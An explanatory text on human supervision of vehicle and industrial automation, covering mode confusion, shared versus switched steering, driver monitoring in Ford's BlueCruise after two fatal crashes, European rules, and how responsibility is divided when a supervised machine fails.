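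Mode confusion means acting as if the automation were in a different state from the one it is in. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it among airline pilots in the 1990s. They argued that a person using a simple device gets into the wrong mode through her own action, and can avoid mistakes by remembering what she last selected. Newer automation has many more modes and can change between them without instruction, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a protection limit, so the pilot has to monitor the automation's state as well as the aircraft's. Sarter and Woods found that even experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked and were sometimes surprised by what the automation did.

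A likely example is the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew used the same knob to set the autopilot's descent angle or vertical speed, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the most probable explanation was that the pilots had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

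At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, descending at 3.3 degrees means losing about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft came down roughly four times as fast as intended. The display showed "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33" in vertical speed mode. Airbus later changed it to show vertical speed as four digits, which makes the two much harder to confuse.

Adaptive cruise control can produce the same kind of error. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator lightly to close up on the car ahead. On many cars, cruise control stays on but doesn't brake while she presses the pedal. If she then comes to a queue, she may wait for the car to slow down as it usually does. She has changed the mode when she meant only to go a little faster. The Tesla drivers who accidentally switched off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on had a similar problem.

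In these cases the person has final authority and uses it without realising. One remedy is to have fewer modes. Another is to make an override cancel all of the automation at once, as Tesla's single-pull option does for steering and cruise control. This makes the state of the car clearer, but a driver who nudges the wheel also loses the cruise control's braking, which might have helped her.

### Sharing the wheel or switching control

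Sheridan and Verplank distinguish between sharing control and trading it, and sharing may be another way to avoid such surprises. A driver who shares the steering with the automation feels what it is doing and can correct it without switching it off. With traded control, also called switched control, either the driver or the automation steers at any one time.

Supporters of shared control argue that it keeps the driver in practice and aware of what the car is doing. In a 2008 simulator study, Frank Flemisch and colleagues made the automation fail without warning just before a bend. Drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while those who had left the steering to the automation all ran off it.

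The argument against sharing control is that it also preserves the driver's mistakes. In 2020 Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues used a simulator to test emergency steering around a pedestrian. In the switched version, the automation disconnected the driver's steering wheel and took full control. In the two shared versions, the driver could oppose the automation, more easily in one than in the other. When the automation worked as intended, the switched version avoided every collision, but some drivers who shared control still hit the pedestrian. When the researchers made the automation steer into oncoming traffic, the switched version did worst.

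The better design therefore depends on how often the automation is wrong. If it steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, the results imply the following numbers of collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

| Design | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

The automation alone would still perform better if it failed in a quarter of emergencies. But this emergency left a person little time to do better, and a real system would also sometimes swerve when there was no emergency. The case for shared control is stronger in ordinary driving, where the driver has longer to notice an error and can correct it gently.

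Shared steering has other drawbacks. In another simulator study, drivers averaged 113 km/h with it and 106 km/h without it, which offset some of the safety benefit. If the driver starts a lane change that the system hasn't predicted, the two push against each other. When their steering matches, the driver may feel no force from the system and so can't tell by touch whether it is on, which means mode confusion is still possible.

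### The Delft experiment

Most research on the two designs measures how well people drive. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) also asked how much control drivers felt they had. They wanted a way to test for "meaningful human control", a theory about when people remain responsible for what automated systems do.

Twenty-four people from around Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands drove in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. They had no pedals, and the car went at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road. They repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic.

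Each person drove once without automation, then four times with shared control and four times with switched control, in random order. With switched control, the automation gave up all authority as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than slight force, and began to take it back once she had relaxed for a second.

In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it hadn't detected him. The researchers had told participants that the system might make dangerous mistakes and that they had to intervene. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The table shows the main differences in what participants did.

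| Measure | With shared control | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 |

All four differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. The researchers found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other.

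The longer time to collision is the best evidence that shared control was safer. The reaction times and the number of interventions are harder to compare, because the researchers defined them differently for each design. With shared control, a reaction began when the driver's force opposed the automation's, but with switched control it began when authority passed to the driver. Part of the large difference between the designs may come from these definitions.

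George and colleagues also tested 15 predicted links between what drivers did and how they felt, and confirmed only one. The more a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less she felt that the car understood her intentions. This result is fairly convincing, because its *p*-value of 0.001 stays significant after a strict correction for 15 tests. The car followed a recorded path and didn't understand anyone's intentions, so drivers' sense of being understood came from how the wheel felt.

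Unexpectedly, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control, although they had left themselves less time. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may give the driver a stronger sense of having done something. This result would not be significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it is a reason not to judge a design by how much control people say they have.

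In unplanned comparisons, drivers rated shared control higher for control, safety and trust, but they felt about equally responsible with both designs. The researchers had told them beforehand that they were responsible, which seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible even when the car had just steered them towards a motorcyclist.

The researchers call their results preliminary evidence for the method, not general findings about drivers. All the participants were between 23 and 36 years old, and many had little experience of automated cars. They faced no real danger, drove for about 14 minutes in total and couldn't brake. Both designs were deliberately simple, and the switched one gave no warnings or requests to take over. A single question also can't cover everything control or responsibility involves.

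The type of failure tested matters at least as much, because in every automated drive the automation was wrong about the motorcyclist and the driver could see it, which favours a design that makes correction easy. George and colleagues recommend next testing the opposite case, in which the automation has more information than the driver, for example about a vehicle in her blind spot.

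## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

The drivers in the Delft simulator knew that the car might steer them into danger, and it did so within minutes. On a motorway, this may not happen for months, so many carmakers fit a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to infer whether the driver is attentive and warns her or slows the car if she doesn't seem to be.

### What a car can and can't measure

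The oldest method is to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. This is cheap because electric power steering already needs a torque sensor, but torque is weak evidence of attention. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. A torque sensor can also miss a relaxed hand, or register a weight hung on the wheel as if it were a hand. Some cars instead have a touch sensor in the rim, which detects a relaxed hand, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message.

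A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. Software uses its images to estimate where her head is pointing, where her eyes are looking and how far her eyelids are open. Head direction alone is a crude guide, because she can read a screen by moving only her eyes. Gaze is a better guide, but the camera in the Ford Mustang Mach-E can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, which is 2.6 inches (7 cm) at the distance of the windscreen's lower edge. That is accurate enough to tell the road from the centre screen, but not always the bottom of the windscreen from the top of the dashboard.

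Tracking a driver's eyelids is mainly useful for detecting sleepiness. A common measure is the share of time the eyelids are at least 80% closed, which separates a drowsy driver's long closures from ordinary blinks.

No sensor can measure whether a driver understands what she sees, and the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track would have looked attentive on camera. Understanding depends partly on what a driver expects. The NTSB describes an experiment in which half of the video clips contained a sudden hazard, such as a car entering the driver's lane, and people could recognise the hazard from less than half a second of video. In another experiment, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of them. A driver supervising a reliable car on a quiet road is in a situation much closer to the second experiment.

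### From a glance to an alert

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, shows how monitoring works in practice. In the 2022 Mach-E it follows these steps:

1. The software estimates which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the centre screen or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
2. When her gaze leaves the windscreen, a five-second timer starts.
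3. When the time runs out, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If she is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime three seconds later.
4. If she still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that she can feel.
5. If that fails too, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

Some systems add a lock-out, like the one-week suspension that Tesla introduced with the Autopilot recall.

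The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the timer's length. In the Mach-E, looking at the road for 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset it. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At 30 metres per second, she would travel 144 metres between glances.

### San Antonio

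The driver in the San Antonio crash of 24 February 2024 nearly fit this pattern. He was 44, driving home to Houston, and following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The motorway was straight and lit, and an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the stationary Honda for about 12 seconds.

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

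All three looks at the screen were shorter than two seconds, the longest that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays recommend, and they become alarming only when added together. A stricter limit on single glances wouldn't have solved this, because a timer short enough to catch them would also go off when drivers checked their mirrors and blind spots.

The car had also alerted him twice for longer looks away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert meant that he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. The NTSB adds these periods to the four seconds at the end and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Most of the first period came before those 30 seconds, so the total covers a slightly longer span. He may also have looked away at times for which there are no data.

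The second alert is more troubling. It came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. No further alert followed, so the driver must have looked up at least briefly, but he went back to the screen. The alert had returned his eyes to the road, as Ford intended, but it made no difference. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes, he also said he had definitely been paying attention.

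### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed both men.

The Mach-E's driver had received one alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded her as looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But an image the camera took two seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone.

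NTSB investigators tested this explanation in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site. They seated a man of similar height in the same position and recorded how the system classified his gaze as he looked at various points. When he looked at a phone held above the steering wheel, upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column below the phone and can't see what is between the wheel and the windscreen. The test doesn't prove that she was reading her phone, but it shows that she could have done so without an alert.

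She had also been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital test to estimate that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A later test also found cannabis. She was driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, which gave the car about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. Because of a bend in the road, she could have seen the stopped cars for at most five seconds at her speed, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her swerved around them at the last moment.

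Any one of these factors might have been enough to cause the crash, so it is hard to say how much a better camera would have helped. Limiting the car's speed looks more promising. Ford's cars have a version of adaptive cruise control that reads speed limit signs, but drivers don't have to use it with BlueCruise, and they can set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit. Even with this feature on, the car could have entered the roadworks at 65 mph.

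### Drunk and sleepy drivers

Ford designed the Mach-E's monitoring camera to detect distraction, not alcohol or drowsiness. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when she is steering. When the automation steers, the car loses that evidence while the driver has less to keep her awake.

A camera can look for closing eyelids instead, but a single image can't reliably show whether a driver is dozing or looking down, because eyelids drop in both cases. In an image taken two seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye is partly open, as if he were dozing, but the gaze record shows that he was looking at the centre screen. The software has to follow the eyelids for longer to tell the difference.

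The car also needs a suitable response once it detects the problem. A chime may wake a sleeping driver, but it can't sober up a drunk one. If the driver doesn't respond, the car could stop in its lane, but that endangers other people, as it does after a failed takeover. Some cars sold in Europe have an emergency function that instead steers the car to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder.

The NTSB wants all new cars, automated or not, to detect when a driver is impaired by alcohol and to prevent or limit driving. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to adopt a rule on impaired driving technology by November 2024. NHTSA missed the deadline. It planned to finish analysing public comments by November 2026 and had set no date for proposing a rule. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a drunk driver. Most of those drivers were presumably driving without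 automation, so this technology could save far more lives than any improvement in how drivers supervise partial automation.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

In letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation. The systems should:

- warn about short glances that add up over a longer period
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it
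- time their alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible

The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. It also wants BlueCruise to work only when automatic emergency braking (AEB) is on, and to allow less speeding. The NTSB can't enforce these recommendations. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA later told the board that SAE had shown little interest, and there is still no US standard.

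Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". The company pointed out that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and it called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents".

Alcohol was an important factor in the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, the Honda's driver was drunk, which may explain why his car was standing there but not why the Ford driver failed to see it. Police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking. The absence of a defect doesn't answer the NTSB's criticism, which was of the design. The timer was designed to reset after 0.2 seconds.

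Ford also said that neither AEB nor the speed-limit feature was a factor, but the NTSB lists AEB's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing cause in San Antonio and the poor integration of the speed feature as one in Philadelphia. Ford's statement that BlueCruise has required AEB to be on since version 1.4 is better supported. In the older cars, drivers could switch AEB off and keep using BlueCruise until they next started the car. This was a bad option to offer, but neither driver had used it, so removing it wouldn't have prevented these crashes.

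NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. It moved its own investigation of BlueCruise to a more thorough stage in January 2025, according to CBT News, and the investigation was still open when the NTSB issued its findings.

### Do safeguards change what drivers do?

The IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. Its testers check, among other things, whether the camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether the car detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the system. It rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings measure how hard a system is to misuse, not how often its users crash. Consumer Reports also rates these systems and has reached different conclusions about some of the same cars.

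Drivers respond to alerts, but they also learn how the alerts work. In *Finding Windows of Opportunity*, a 2025 study that the NTSB cites, Alexandra Mueller of the IIHS and her colleagues observed people using a system that required their hands on the wheel. On average, drivers received a first warning every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at motorway speed. Over the weeks, they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings. They seem to have learned how much the system would allow.

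A different approach is to share the steering with the driver. "Cooperative" systems, a simple form of shared control, keep lane centring on while she steers within her lane, for example to leave more room for a lorry. Non-cooperative systems switch it off whenever she steers. People respond faster when their hands are already on the wheel, so a design that encourages them to steer might help them intervene faster.

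*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Half had Fords or Nissans, whose systems were cooperative, and half had Teslas or General Motors cars, whose systems were not. The owners watched three videos from a car in the left lane of a motorway and said what they would do. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, a pickup with a trailer was driving on the lane line beside them. The third was the same as the second, except that the trailer first swung from side to side.

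Owners of cooperative systems were more likely to want to steer towards the side of the lane in all three cases. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel in the two videos with the pickup. This fits the idea that cooperative steering keeps drivers involved, but a survey can only record what people expect to do, and buyers of different makes may differ in other ways.

Most owners in every group also believed that their own system was cooperative, and for half of them this was wrong. If the design does influence drivers, it is probably through how the wheel feels when they steer rather than what they know about the design. Neither of the Ford drivers in the fatal crashes was steering, although BlueCruise would have let them.

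Making the steering slightly less precise may help too. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that drivers notice when a car wanders a little within its lane and stay more engaged as a result. This is one way around a dilemma that Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, sees in partial automation. A system that often fails is dangerous but keeps its driver alert, while drivers stop paying close attention to one that seldom fails. Slight wandering reminds drivers that the system isn't perfect without putting anyone at risk. But it only works if their hands are on the wheel, so it doesn't suit hands-free systems.

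### Europe's tests and rules

European requirements for driver monitoring are stricter than any in the United States. Since July 2026, every new car in the EU has had to warn a distracted driver, whether or not automation is on. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, goes further and gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes. The table compares its current protocol, from October 2025, with the 2022 Mach-E.

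| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

With a three-second limit, the second alert in San Antonio would have come 10 to 13 seconds before the crash instead of 8. The rule on repeated looks might have produced another alert, depending on how long the driver watched the road between looks, which the car didn't record.

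Taken literally, even these rules would let a determined driver spend more than three-quarters of her time looking away from the road. She could look away three times for 2.9 seconds each, with a quick glance at the road in between, then watch the road for two full seconds and repeat. But few people would do this by accident, and the San Antonio driver's distraction doesn't look deliberate.

The rules for partial automation come from UN Regulation 171, which applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and allowed them to look away for up to five seconds. Regulators then began to consider allowing hands-free driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The EU had already exempted Ford and BMW from the hands-on requirement.

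In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze (2024) argued that both should be banned at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. He objects partly because he thinks they are unfair to the driver. As the car does more, she is left mainly to supervise, which people do badly and driving schools don't teach, yet she remains responsible for a lane change she neither started nor approved. He also considers the approach flawed because regulators accept a limited machine on the grounds that a person supervises it, but then need a camera to monitor that person. If carmakers want a car that changes lanes by itself, he would prefer them to build it at Level 3.

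The argument for hands-free driving is that having hands on the wheel is poor evidence of attention. On the Swedish test track, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't. If a camera checks that the driver is watching the road, the hands-on rule may add little except false alarms for people with a light grip. A common regulation would also let authorities set conditions for all manufacturers, instead of granting exemptions to one at a time.

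This argument is reasonable for a driver who fails to react at all, because holding the wheel won't save her. It is weaker for one who does react, since she loses time reaching for the wheel and then tends to steer less accurately. It is weaker still for manoeuvres that the car starts. A car holding its lane is easy to predict, but a driver who doesn't know it is about to pull out can't check the mirrors until it has started. Requiring her to confirm each lane change would put her back in the loop with little extra effort, because lane changes are infrequent. Regulators have amended the regulation since Mütze wrote, but his objection applies to any Level 2 system that works this way.

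In September 2025, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard that would require partial automation systems to monitor both whether the driver is holding the wheel and where she is looking.

### Alternatives to monitoring

Carmakers use monitoring to try to make drivers better at supervising automation, a job that doesn't suit people. They could instead restrict, reduce or eliminate that job.

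Restricting where the system works can help whatever the driver's state of mind. Ford already limits hands-free driving to mapped motorways and speeds up to 80 mph. Both crashes happened within those limits, which suggests that they are too generous. Hands-free driving was available in the Philadelphia roadworks because the lanes were still wide enough. With hands on the wheel, BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph, but the US standard for AEB requires cars to avoid a collision completely only up to 62 mph. The NTSB recommends setting maximum speeds that match what the car's safety systems can do. This seems the most useful of its proposals, since it would have helped even a drunk driver looking at her phone. But drivers would complain about a car that slowed to 45 mph in empty roadworks at night, and a car that misread a sign could slow abruptly in traffic.

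Better sensing would also make the supervising driver's job easier. Euro NCAP tests whether adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary car at speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph), well above the speed at which the Mach-E's cruise control stops responding to stationary cars.

Carmakers could also automate less, by leaving out lane centring but keeping AEB and the systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane. Drivers would lose comfort but, as far as anyone can show, no safety. Many drivers value that comfort, though, so a carmaker that dropped lane centring while its competitors kept it would probably lose customers.

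Removing the need for a supervisor is the most complete solution and the furthest away. Noble reports that Ford and General Motors both plan to introduce systems in 2028 that let the driver take her eyes off the road. At Level 3 she would still have to take over on request, and she might not be ready. In the meantime, BlueCruise alone is in 2.5 million vehicles, and the NTSB asked Ford to change only its new vehicles.

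## Who is responsible when a supervised machine fails

Partial automation relies on a driver to supervise it, and when it fails she is the first person the police question. Whether she is responsible depends on which of three things the word means:

- Causal responsibility means that what she did or failed to do made a difference to the outcome.
- Moral responsibility means that she deserves blame or praise for it.
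- Legal responsibility means that the law makes her answer for it, for example by paying compensation or going to prison.

A driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a cyclist has caused the injury but doesn't deserve blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm done by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. A driver who texts on an empty road and hits nobody has done something wrong without causing harm.

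### Does blame require control?

A common defence of supervisors goes like this:

- People are answerable only for what they could foresee and change.
- A supervisor often can't foresee a machine's failure, or can't act in time to change the result.
- It is therefore unfair to blame the supervisor alone.

The second premise is true of many people in the accidents and experiments described so far, such as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. It is less clearly true of a driver who chose to stop watching.

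On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes about 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. He couldn't have reacted to anything while he was reaching for the phone, so a strict reading of the first premise would excuse him. But it would also excuse a drunk driver too slow to brake. The premise needs an exception for people who knowingly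 give up control, because they are answerable for what follows.

McGee had plenty of warning that he was driving inattentively. In three months, he had collected 23 "strikeouts", Tesla's penalty for it. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. He also testified that he knew it was his job to respond to stop signs.

It is less clear what he foresaw. He thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. If he missed or forgot it, he was relying on a function he had switched off by pressing the accelerator, which is a form of mode confusion.

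So the defence mostly fails for McGee, but it concludes only that blaming the supervisor *alone* is unfair, and that can still be right. Tesla had records of his strikeouts and did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said Autosteer was intended for motorways and similar roads, but the car let him use it on a country road with junctions. If two people could each have prevented a death and neither did, each can bear full moral blame for it. The shares have to add up to 100% only when a court divides up compensation.

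Responsibility also depends on whether the supervisor chose to stop paying attention. Reaching for a phone is a choice, but losing focus after half an hour of uneventful watching mostly isn't. It seems wrong to blame a supervisor for something nearly anyone would do in her place, and more reasonable to blame the people who designed the job.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control.

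One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

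The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started it. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission recommended better control-room design but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

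Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation while its screen indicated that it had not. People blamed the manufacturer. The overdoses came to light slowly, after months of inquiries, and the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong had been their patients' pain. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a sudden, highly publicised accident.

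Her evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The concept is also easy to overuse. Calling blame misplaced requires first working out how much of it the operator deserved, which is difficult in the case that opens her article.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

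The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and didn't correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Elish cites a report that this braking would probably have stopped the car in time. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

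Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

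Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But her employer knew, or should have known, that one person watching a car drive the same streets for hours would lose concentration, and it had removed both the second person and the Volvo's automatic braking as backups. Vasquez was still a crumple zone, because she was the only one convicted of a crime, although others further from the crash could also have prevented the death.

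### Meaningful human control

A theory called meaningful human control tries to say what has to be true of a system for people to remain responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory in 2018. George and colleagues, who tested it in the Delft experiment, summarise its two conditions:

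- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people.
- Tracing: it is possible to trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one person.

In the original theory, the person to whom a failure is traced must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may fairly hold her responsible for what it does.

The Mustang Mach-E's cruise control doesn't slow down for stationary cars at 70 mph. It therefore tracks the reasons of Ford's engineers, who wanted to avoid needless braking, but not those of a driver who wants to avoid hitting a stationary car. The engineers chose this limit and the manual didn't mention it, so responsibility for it is easier to trace to Ford than to the driver, even though she is on the loop.

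By this theory, people can have meaningful control over a machine without operating it directly. An airbag responds to what its designers and passengers want, although nobody can intervene while it inflates. A person who approves every action may still lack meaningful control if she doesn't understand what she is approving.

The theory is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. If a driver wants to do 70 mph on a residential street and the car prevents it, the car tracks the reasons of lawmakers and residents instead of hers. George and colleagues point to work that distinguishes a driver's immediate reasons from the more distant ones of designers and regulators, but that distinction doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority. Tracing is also a weak requirement if one person is enough to satisfy it, because a company could appoint a well-informed supervisor for each machine,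 even one with no power to change the design.

### Measuring a person's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (whose distinction between compliance and reliance came up earlier) have proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a system's actions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines her share of causal responsibility as

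share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action the system finally takes, and *Y* is what the machine has measured and recommended. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible actions have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about *Z* once *Y* is known. If *Y* predicts *Z* perfectly, the person has contributed nothing.

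Suppose the hospital technician who confirms changes to patients' drip rates uses software that recommends an increase in half of all cases and no change in the other half. She does the opposite in 10% of cases of each kind. The uncertainty about the final action, *H*(*Z*), is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits, so her share of the responsibility is 47%.

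| How often she departs from the recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of cases | 8% |
| 10% of cases | 47% |
| 50% of cases | 100% |

The technician who always presses the button is formally in the loop, but her share is correctly zero. In the last row, the recommendation does not affect what happens, so the action is entirely hers.

But the measure doesn't distinguish good decisions from random ones. Someone who rejected one recommendation in ten at random would also score 47%, without helping any patient. The measure is also an average over all the situations the system encounters, so it can't show who caused a particular accident. And because it covers only causal responsibility, a technician who is told to check each dose and never does has a share of zero, which doesn't excuse the failure to check.

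Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with how people behaved in two laboratory experiments when classifying items with an automated aid. The predictions correlated strongly with both how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task but had a very good aid. They relied on the aid less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was sensible.

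Adding a person to a system may therefore fail to keep humans responsible. As a machine becomes much better than its supervisor, her sensible choice is to follow it, and her share of the responsibility falls towards zero regardless of her job description. Real systems are more complicated than these tasks, and Douer and Meyer call their demonstration of the method in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) "clearly an initial step".

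### The Benavides verdict

Courts have to decide who is responsible because they have to decide who pays. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for the Key Largo crash to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not on trial because he had settled with the victims separately.

The jury valued the harm at about $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of it, or about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

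Tesla's supporters argue that the driver alone was to blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a restriction that kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

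Florida courts consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They judge the product by what was technically possible when the company made it. The business groups say that none of the three features was customary in 2019, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane would have caused more phantom braking.

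The point about braking is serious, because it is hard to reduce false alarms without missing hazards. The argument is weaker for the other two features, a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways. General Motors' Super Cruise had combined them since 2017, so they were clearly possible, though uncommon.

It is harder to say whether they would have prevented this crash. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. But a driver who has to steer has a strong reason not to look at the floor for long.

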